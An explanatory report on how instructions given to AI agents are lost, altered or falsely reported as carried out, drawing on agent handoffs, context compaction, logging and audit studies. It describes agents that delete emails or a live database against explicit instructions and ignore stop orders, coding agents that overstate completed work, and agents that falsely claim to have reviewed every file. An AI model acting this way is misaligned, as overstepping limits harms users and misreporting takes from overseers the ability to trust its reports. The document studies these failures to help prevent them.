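# Logging and acknowledging instructions given to AI agents

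## What happens when an AI agent is given an instruction?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions and takes them through tools such as email, a database or a payment service. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its input and picks a tool, and the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes an answer.

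People give agents instructions in ordinary language, and agents often hand parts of the work to other agents. The agent that divides up a task is called an orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are called sub-agents. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of this kind of delegation, mainstream products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support it. Between the person's request and the final answer, several agents replace the text they receive with new text, and the person usually reads only the final answer. People can use acknowledgements and logs to find out what happened to the request in between.

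### An instruction with three requirements

Suppose the purchasing manager of a company writes this to an agent:

> Cancel the old laptop order by Friday. Find a supplier for 200 laptops at no more than £900 each. Do not place an order until I approve.

A requirement is one separately checkable part of an instruction. The cancellation is a duty with a Friday deadline. The £900 is a limit on how the agent may carry out another duty, the search for a supplier. The last sentence is a prohibition that lasts until the manager gives approval.

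The evidence needed to check whether an agent followed an instruction depends on the instruction. A cancellation should leave a dated confirmation from the old supplier. Checking a price limit takes a quotation and agreement about what the figure covers. A laptop priced at £900 before 20% VAT costs £1,080 with it, and the manager did not say which price she meant. Obeying a prohibition on ordering leaves no record, so someone has to check every place where the agent could have put an order and confirm that there is none.

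### From the manager to the tool and back

The manager is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal from the delegator, who assigns a particular task. The manager is both at first. When the orchestrator assigns a task to the sub-agent, it becomes the delegator for that task, but the manager remains the principal, to whom the agents are answerable for the work.

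*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. A sub-agent that is to cancel the old order needs access to the company's ordering system, and the same access may well allow it to place a new one. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a working draft for the body that develops internet standards, therefore specifies that each sub-agent receives a narrower authorisation than its parent holds. An agent that delegates work thus passes on both instructions and permissions, which need not match.

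One agent passes work to the next through a handoff, a message or document that contains the instruction. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator that can either act itself or call a sub-agent much as it would call any other tool. The sub-agent normally starts with an empty conversation, so it depends heavily on what the orchestrator writes in the call. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the prompt in the call is the only content that the parent agent passes down, so it has to include file paths and earlier decisions. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a similar system for writing machine-checkable mathematics, in which the orchestrator gives the sub-agent its instructions, notes, files and model, but the sub-agent cannot see the orchestrator's own conversation.

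This isolation is useful because models tend to perform worse as their input grows, and separate sub-agents can work at the same time without filling the orchestrator's context, the text its model can read at once. Anthropic also offers a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation. A fork avoids the rewriting at the handoff but loses the benefit of a short, clean context.

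The sub-agent then turns the handoff into a tool call by filling in the fields that the tool provides. If the cancellation function has a field for an order number but none for a deadline, the call omits the Friday deadline. After the tool returns a result, the sub-agent writes a final message, and the parent receives only that message. The searches, errors and second attempts stay in the sub-agent's own conversation. Anthropic warns developers that the parent may summarise even the final message in its own answer, unless they instruct it to reproduce the message verbatim.

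Here is how the cancellation might fare on the round trip:

| Text | Writer | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Manager | Cancel the old laptop order by Friday. |
| Handoff | Orchestrator | Cancel laptop order 4471. |
| Tool call | Sub-agent | cancel_order, order number 4471 |
| Tool result | Ordering system | Request received. Awaiting supplier's confirmation. |
| Sub-agent's report | Sub-agent | Order 4471 has a cancellation in progress. |
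| Final answer | Orchestrator | I have cancelled the old laptop order. |

No single step here looks outrageous. The deadline disappears at the handoff, and a pending request becomes a finished cancellation in the last line.

An agent can also rewrite its own working text through context compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter summary when the conversation grows too long. The agent then works from the summary and can no longer see anything the summary omits.

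The manager's message is the oldest text in the conversation, so it is the first to be summarised. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests that developers write their own summarising prompt if the default summary "drops something a later turn needs". Developers can also keep the most recent turns word for word, but that does little to preserve a prohibition the manager stated once, at the beginning. With OpenAI's version, a person cannot check what was kept, because the compacted item is encrypted and, according to the documentation, "not intended to be human-interpretable".

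### Four failures

A requirement can go wrong in four ways before the manager reads the final answer. It may be lost as it is passed down, or its meaning may change. It may arrive intact but lead to no action or the wrong action. Finally, an agent may report it as done when it was not, which is a false completion report. All four have occurred in experiments.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models can build working agents for businesses, includes a clear example of an instruction being lost. One task was to build an agent that reviews contracts. The orchestrator's instructions gave the name of the field in which each contract would arrive, "file_data". When the orchestrator handed the coding to a sub-agent, it left out this name and described the document text as whatever was in the input. The sub-agent guessed three other field names,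 and the finished program never read the contract.

An altered instruction is harder to spot, because the sub-agent receives something complete and sensible. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the release years of books. One book, *The Calamity Club*, was too recent for the model to know. The orchestrator assumed it was a film and asked its sub-agent for "the most notable film or short film" of that title. In the laptop case, an orchestrator could similarly change "no more than £900" to "a budget of around £900". A sub-agent might then find a supplier at £940 and report an offer within budget. That report would be consistent with the handoff, so comparing the two would not reveal that the original instruction had been broken.

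Instructions are more prone to loss and alteration in longer chains of agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. If agents in a chain comply with whatever does not break a hard rule, they pass on small mismatches of intent from one to the next. Paraphrasing is enough to lose or alter part of an instruction, but how often this happens has to be measured.

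Sometimes an agent receives a requirement but doesn't carry it out. In one of Srivastava and colleagues' runs, the model GPT-OSS-120B printed a command as ordinary text instead of calling the tool that runs commands, so nothing ran. That failure produced an error message, but a failure in a banking agent built by Claude Opus 4.8 did not. The agent's written policy described actions for which it had no tool. In one test conversation, it verified the customer's identity, identified the type of dispute, and then transferred the customer without filing the dispute. The conversation ended normally, with no recorded error. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent that lacks a given tool works without it, and no error or permission request appears. A sub-agent that received the right handoff but had no access to the ordering system could therefore leave the old laptop order standing without any error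 appearing.

Srivastava and colleagues' list of safety failures includes agents that claim work they did not do or report test results they did not obtain. They classify these false reports as deceptive behaviour, but the table above shows that a report can be false without deception if it summarises a requested action as done. An agent can also misinform the person by omission. In a test by Stojanovska and colleagues, a sub-agent could not open a World Bank page because the site blocked bots. It did not tell the orchestrator, which kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

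Telling the failures apart matters because they need different repairs, such as a new tool for a sub-agent that lacks one, or a better handoff when a deadline never reached the sub-agent. Srivastava and colleagues made this kind of distinction for every program that mishandled its inputs or outputs. They checked whether the orchestrator ever had the missing field name and whether any of its calls to a sub-agent contained it. If the orchestrator had the name but no call contained it, they counted a loss at the handoff. If a call did contain it, they attributed the error to the sub-agent. The method is simple but requires the text of the messages.

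### What ordinary software logs leave out

Most software logs do not record the text of an instruction. They were developed for programs whose instructions are their code, so a record that one program called another, when, and with what result was usually enough to work out what had happened. Developers could read the code to see why. An agent's behaviour depends on what someone told it in the conversation, and its code is the same whether a manager said £900 or £9,000.

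OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for the records software emits about its own operation, recommends recording the name of each tool an agent uses. Recording the values passed to the tool and the result it returns is optional. The default is not to record the model's instructions, inputs or outputs. NVIDIA's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content* describes a product whose traces, by default, include timing, model names and token counts (a measure of how much text the model handled) but not the wording of prompts and responses.

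Imagine that the manager finds this entry on Thursday afternoon:

`Thu 14:02  execute_tool place_order  status: ok`

The log entry would be the same whether she approved the order at two o'clock, the orchestrator left the prohibition out of its handoff, or the sub-agent received the prohibition and ordered anyway. In the first case, nobody did anything wrong. Kuehlewind and Birkholz make the same complaint about financial logs, which typically record "payment executed" without linking it to anyone's intent, approval or delegation. The log is even less useful for the cancellation, because if no agent ever attempted it, there is no entry.

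OpenTelemetry does not record prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and may be sensitive, storing them costs money, and the engineers who monitor a system's performance should not necessarily read its users' messages. Developers can switch full recording on, or keep the content in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference in the log. Even when the log omits the text, it is often saved elsewhere. Anthropic's developer kit, for instance, saves each sub-agent's transcript in its own file. The developer's earlier choices determine whether anyone can still find that file some months later and connect it to the manager's request.

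### Acknowledgement, logging and audit

An acknowledgement is a reply, sent while the work is under way, that states how far an instruction has got. It is useful because problems can still be fixed at that stage. If the manager learns on Wednesday that the sub-agent has no deadline, she can still supply one. Agent software already produces simple replies like this. In Anthropic's kit, a call to a sub-agent can return the status "async_launched" when the sub-agent starts in the background and "completed" when it finishes, and the kit marks the output as partial if the sub-agent ran out of turns. These replies cover the sub-agent's run but not whether it received the full instruction, so a sub-agent that never received the Friday deadline can still return "completed".

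Logging produces a lasting record for people who were not watching. The record has to outlast the agents, since a sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds and a dispute over a purchase it made may begin months later. A log can show the handoff in which the Friday deadline was lost, though it cannot undo the loss.

In an audit, as Kuehlewind and Birkholz describe it, an auditor checks afterwards whether the recorded behaviour matched what the user intended and what the agent had permission to do at the time. The auditor does not have to trust the agent, because the user's side, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records. An auditor of the laptop order could therefore compare the agent's report with what the ordering system recorded. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude.

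An auditor also needs to know that the records are the original ones, and two cryptographic tools help with that. One is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing £900 to £950 gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same fingerprint. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that an outside party register only the hash of a sensitive conversation, while the company keeps control of the conversation itself.

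A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses that key to compute the signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text has not changed since. A valid signature on the handoff in the table would show that the orchestrator's key had signed the words "Cancel laptop order 4471", but the missing deadline would not make the signature invalid.

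## How do instructions get lost or changed before anyone acts on them?

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people connect to their own email and other services, deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began clearing messages in bulk. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her computer to kill the program.

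Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, and that the agent "lost my original instruction" during the compaction. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes an agent that ignored her commands. These are different failures, because an agent can only ignore a rule that is still in its context.

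The agent's own account doesn't show whether it still had the rule during the deletions. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question contained the rule, so the agent could have given that answer either way. The loss of the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she worded that order differently each time, and readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop".

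### A controlled version of the incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly staged a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running on the model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, but not to act until the user said so. The delete tool had no approval step, so the instruction was the emails' only protection. A script sent the user's messages, which told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it using OpenClaw's summarising prompt, and the agent continued from the summary.

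The researchers produced 20 compacted conversations this way and continued each one five times, with slightly different wordings of "keep going". The agent made no unauthorised deletions before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the scripted user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%). In one example, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so "keep going" became an order to delete. The 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, so the percentages are less certain than if they came from 100 independent trials.

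Lost text does not explain the 13 remaining failures, because the agent had just received the rule again. In one, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### Why summaries leave rules out

A summariser has to discard nearly everything. When Wang and colleagues compacted conversations of 100,000 tokens, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter. In its default prompt, Anthropic asks for whatever would help the agent continue, such as the current state and the next steps. A summary of the laptop purchase could satisfy that request with only the supplier's name, the price and "next step: place the order". Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that rules disappear because an agent can continue a task without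 them, even though it needs them to continue correctly.

A rule's position in a conversation also affects whether it survives summarization. Wang and colleagues inserted rules at different points in long tool-using conversations and had gpt-oss-120b summarize them with OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The summaries kept 36% of the rules from the user's first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Halving the length of the conversation raised the share kept from the first message to 59% but barely changed the share kept from the last. The researchers infer that a rule survives better when it is close to the request for a summary. This is a problem because people usually state their rules at the start.

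When a program compacts repeatedly, it writes each new summary from the last one, so a rule left out of one summary stays out unless someone restates it. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) tested the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the instruction files of 20 real agents. They found that 53% of safety rules remained after one round and 10% after five.

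The model that writes a summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to break those rules. In one test, each of three models acted on summaries written by itself and by the other two. With summaries by GLM-5.1, agents broke the rules between 7% and 13% of the time, whichever model acted. When GLM-5.1 itself acted on a summary by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it broke them 53% of the time. A company that tests only the acting model could therefore miss the cause of the violations.

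### Which instructions disappear

Estimates of how many instructions survive vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that 17% of the rules they inserted survived on average, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' requirements survived in real coding sessions.

Much of the gap probably comes from what Wang and colleagues tested. They inserted 15 rules, such as using metric units or leaving the user to send any emails, into long conversations about other things. Their average includes two compaction methods that don't ask a language model for a summary and kept almost nothing. It also covers widely varying results, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping anywhere from 6.7% to 98% of the rules depending on the conversation and the prompt. But the unrelated conversation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the best method kept only 28.6% of 126 rules that people had written in real software requests.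 Most of the summarisers were open-weight models, some of them small.

Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. They used a language model to extract 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction, and to judge whether each was still in the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% of the requirements overall. They dropped only 6.2% of feature requests, the most common kind, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. When a model from another family did the judging, the overall loss was 24.5%, but feature requests were still dropped less often than the other two kinds.

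Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover a feature request from the files it has already written, while an instruction such as "don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation. The purchasing manager's instruction includes both a request and a prohibition. The agent could reread the quotations and notes from its search for 200 laptops, but it would have no such record of her prohibition on ordering.

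In related work, Chen found that compaction raised violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. The increase was only 6 points for acts that models often refuse without any instruction, such as destroying a production database. A safety test built around obviously dangerous requests would miss most of the added violations.

### Does a lost rule lead to a broken one?

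Compaction often does little harm to the work itself. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long tasks, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and varied how much text could build up before the program compacted it. GPT-5.4 had similar scores at the lowest setting, with about 15 compactions per run, and at the highest, with 2. Claude Opus 4.6's scores also changed little. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on the research papers.

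The summaries steadily lost rules, which these scores don't show. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no code derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

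Salle and colleagues then found only weak evidence that agents broke rules more often when a summary had dropped them. In the rebuilding task, agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, they violated 7 of 24 dropped requirements and 26 of 137 kept ones. The violation rate was higher after a loss in both comparisons, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain some of the cheating, because 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first summary.

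Chen found that, across seven models, no agent broke a rule while it had the full conversation, but agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions after compaction. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where it survived compaction and in 40% of the 63 where it did not.

The difference is probably due mainly to opportunity. Chen ended every session with a request for the forbidden act, whereas half of the dropped requirements in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions never became relevant again. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of opportunity directly, using five models in simulated office and computing tasks. There were no violations when the agent had lost the rule but had no tool with which to break it. When the agent had such a tool, the violation rate was 9% if it still had the rule and 55% if it had lost it.

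Ying and colleagues also found that, in four kinds of task, agents committed no violations when they had either the full conversation or a summary that kept the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, they committed violations in 87% of runs. The experimenters removed the rules on purpose and used tasks that had already produced many violations, so 87% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The result for the faithful summary suggests that developers can keep using compaction if the summaries keep the rules.

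### When a requirement survives as a remark

A requirement can also remain in the text but no longer be presented as binding. Suppose the orchestrator tells its sub-agent, "The manager's approval is still outstanding, but that's a formality and shouldn't delay the order." A search for "approval" would find the requirement, but the orchestrator has told the sub-agent it can order without it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this using what they call blockers, conditions that someone must meet before work can go ahead. In one of their tasks, an agent has to send a document to an outside company, but the security team has not approved it. They describe a blocker with four fields:

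- the work must stop;
- a particular condition is unmet;
- a particular person or team can resolve it;
- the agent may do something else in the meantime, such as request approval.

Each run had three stages. A reviewer with the full record identified the blocker. A separate model call wrote the handoff. An executor then chose an action from the handoff and some details of the task, without seeing the full policy. The main experiment covered 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer found the blocker correctly in every run and nobody granted any new permission, so the reviewer's judgement should still have applied when the executor acted.

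Sun and colleagues compared five kinds of rewriting with a handoff that left the blocker unchanged. When the blocker was unchanged, it always survived and the executor never chose a forbidden action. The table pairs their results with invented examples from the laptop order. Where they tested several versions of one kind of rewriting, the table gives the result for the version that weakened the most blockers.

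| Kind of handoff | What might become of "Do not place an order until I approve" | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several steps | "Supplier found, price agreed, ready to order." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Absorption into a plan | "Order on Friday and tidy up the approval along the way." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated agreement that the risk is low | "We all see this as a routine purchase." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
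| Passing responsibility on | "Whoever places the order can check about approval." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Appeal to a precedent | "She approved a similar order in March." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Passing responsibility on led to the most forbidden actions, even though compression damaged more blockers. A vague duty to check lets each agent assume that another has checked or will check. Models also differed widely. Across all conditions, including unchanged handoffs, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of blockers and never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its reasoning mode weakened 64.8% and chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs.

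These figures measure how much damage each kind of rewriting does, not how often agents rewrite instructions that way in ordinary work. Sun and colleagues deliberately introduced the deadlines, the repeated reassurance and the precedents. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, which must have raised the rate of forbidden actions. The multi-step handoffs were simulations that a model wrote in one response.

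The weakening seems real. Five other models, which were not told how each handoff was produced, rated the blocker as having lost its force in 90% of the altered or partly repaired handoffs and under 2% of the well-preserved ones. Small trials in two common agent frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph, gave similar results.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs from the compression tests and ran each through two executors, once unchanged and once with all four fields restored. Restoring the fields raised the share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%, and cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0%.

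The order to stop was the most important field. When the researchers restored every other field, recognition reached only 40.6% and 7% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. Leaving out any one of the other fields produced no forbidden actions. In a separate test, adding only the order to stop eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. An orchestrator should therefore write "do not order" as well as "approval is outstanding". The other fields are still useful because a sub-agent that knows only that it must stop doesn't know whom to ask.

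### How a good outcome can hide a damaged handoff

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 damaged handoffs as they were and told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The blocker was still weakened or lost in 95.3% of the handoffs, so anyone who judged the system by its final actions would have thought the handoffs were fine.

The hidden damage matters when the next agent uses the same handoff without that check, and it can also surface when someone makes a small change to the system. In another comparison, a light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers but caused no forbidden actions, while a more ordinary handoff weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of runs. In the laptop case, the sub-agent might fail to order only because the supplier's website was down. The manager would see that no order had gone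 out and have no reason to suspect that her prohibition had been lost. To find this kind of fault, a tester has to compare the handoff with the original instruction as well as check the result.

### Which remedies work?

Restating the rule is the easiest remedy, and it more than halved the deletions in the inbox experiment. But the user has to know that a compaction has happened and restate the rule before the agent acts. Emphasizing the rule in advance helps a little. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, labelling a rule as an important constraint raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Repeating a rule throughout the conversation also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions, and few people would state a rule even that often.

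Developers can ask the summariser to preserve every lasting rule. On ordinary chat conversations, this one extra instruction raised the share of rules that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another, but most were still lost.

It works much better for the program to store rules outside the text it summarises and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy lasting rules into a register. Between 90% and 95% of the rules survived, depending on the type of conversation, and the agent's model chose the compliant answer to a test question at least 93% of the time. The register did worst on rules about actions in chat conversations, such as "don't act until I tell you to", and missed about one in six of them.

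Chen's version, which keeps the exact wording of a rule and reinserts it after compaction, eliminated violations in all seven models. The rules took up only about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test. The method requires a rule that the program can identify and quote. Zerhoudi and colleagues add a check after each compaction, which restores any missing rule if there is room and otherwise marks the result as unsafe, so that losses don't go unnoticed. With this check, 96% of safety rules survived five rounds.

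After the OpenClaw incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into a memory file, which Tom's Hardware describes as a safeguard that survives compaction. The file helps only if the program reloads it after compaction. When Chen placed a rule in the conversation as a memory entry, compaction raised violations by 45 points, almost as much as for a rule in a user's message. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which the program did not compact.

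A register also needs updating when instructions change. Once the manager approves an order, her prohibition no longer applies, and an agent that keeps rereading it might refuse to buy the laptops. Sun and colleagues recommend recording each change to a requirement with the reason for it.

The remaining option is to return to the principal's original request at each step. Restoring the original rules reduced violations from 62% to none in ten of Ying and colleagues' task types, and in Chen's tests a compaction method that kept the oldest message prevented all violations. Returning to the source also helps when reports travel back up the chain. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that orchestrators that read a document themselves noticed a warning sign in it in all 180 trials, while weaker sub-agents mentioned the sign in only 96 of 180 reports.

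The agent needs the original instruction close to the decision, not just somewhere in the available history. In Wang and colleagues' tool-using conversations, the model chose the compliant answer 65% of the time when the rule was at the start of the full conversation and about 98% of the time when it came right after the summary, compared with 46% without any rule. Another weakness of saving the full history to a file is that an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

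Some sub-agents shouldn't see the whole request, perhaps because it contains confidential information. They would need an exact copy of the requirements that apply to them. Copying protects only against accidental changes, because someone who deliberately alters an instruction can alter the copy too. Signed manifests are meant to address this problem.

Even a rule in plain view may not be enough, since 13 sessions had deletions after a reminder. For actions that are hard to undo, it is safer to build the approval into the tool. If the delete tool in the inbox experiment had required the user's confirmation, an agent that had lost the rule could not have deleted anything without it.

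## How often do agents report work they have not done?

Even when an instruction reaches the right agent intact, the purchasing manager usually learns the outcome from the agent's final message. The model writes that message like any other text, and an ordinary agent program does not check the word "done" against what the tools returned, so an agent can write "done" after a success, a failure or no attempt at all.

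An agent can also report that a task is done when it has done good work in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, a proposal to add code to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request followed a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded the code to the main copy. The tests showed that the code worked but did not check whether it had reached the pull request. The user objected because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another upload, which changed nothing, before it found the mistake and sent the code to the right copy.

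### False claims in ordinary coding sessions

Yang and colleagues took this case from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. To estimate how common such reports are, they drew 500 sessions at random, took one work report from each session that had one, and kept 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second checked the judgements. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the records supported. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and they left a claim unresolved if the records could not settle it.

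By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. An unfaithful claim can be a wrong file count or a mistaken explanation of a bug in a report on work that is otherwise fine, so the 37% is not the share of tasks left unfinished. The logs came from developers who had chosen to publish them, and the researchers present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all coding sessions.

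To identify the kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. An admission is weak evidence by itself, as the OpenClaw agent's answer to Yue showed, so they also checked these claims against the records and set aside 56 that they could not settle. The remaining 339 fell into four categories, with a few claims in more than one.

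| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | "All changes are in place," although some of the controls on the page still lacked the requested menu |
| Misreported observations | 45 | A count of 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | One audio component named as the cause of silence, without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | A new fix reported as "deployed and healthy" when the health check concerned an older version |

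In the largest category, agents said in 110 claims that something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, they said the software would handle a condition that it didn't, and in 56 they treated a real but limited step as proof of a further result. These claims entered the study only because users noticed them, so the proportions may not hold for the 162 reports in the random sample.

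Correcting a false claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took far longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and nearly 13 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records that preceded it. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector's macro-F1, which weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the plain request.

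A reviewer who relied on FaithDetector would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight. The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' judgements, which were sometimes more lenient than the detector's. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked for the file.

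### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, concentrated on a claim that a program can check almost mechanically, namely that an agent has read the files it was asked to review. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

- auditing the security of a billing service;
- reviewing the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure;
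- deciding whether payments software is ready for release;
- checking a collection of mathematical proofs;
- planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog.

The smallest tasks have 100 files and the largest has more than 500 documents. Each task's material fits within every commercial model's context window, so agents didn't need to skip anything for lack of room. The prompts asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

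A program searched the record of each run and counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent or its sub-agents. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. An agent counted as misleading if it claimed a full review or did not mention that it had left files out.

Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 (68%). In those incomplete runs, they falsely claimed a full review in 409, did not mention the unopened files in 213 and admitted the omission in 152. Their reports were therefore misleading in 80% of incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs. The table gives the results for the eight commercial models. The first three columns of figures show shares of all runs, and the last shows a share of incomplete runs.

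| Model | Opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Misleading when incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 48% | 14% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 39% | 1% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 8% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 44% | 31% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 28% | 46% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 34% | 22% | 95% |
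| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 85% |

Gemini refused the security audit, the infrastructure review and the release decision, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100. The four open-weight models gave misleading reports in 65% to 85% of their incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 usually did not mention the files it had not opened, but it would look like the most honest model in a test that counted only explicit false claims.

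Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers made the tasks demanding after simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

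### What users complain about

People who use agents for their own work report the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents handled delegated tasks. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In 679 of the failures (10.3%), the agent misreported its own actions, typically by claiming to have done something it had not. This was the fourth most common of 23 kinds of failure, behind continuing without making progress, ignoring an instruction and departing from a plan. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had left one of them unchanged.

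The best-known complaint of this kind came from Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. According to Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. He also accused it of inventing data and misreporting test results. The agent then told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

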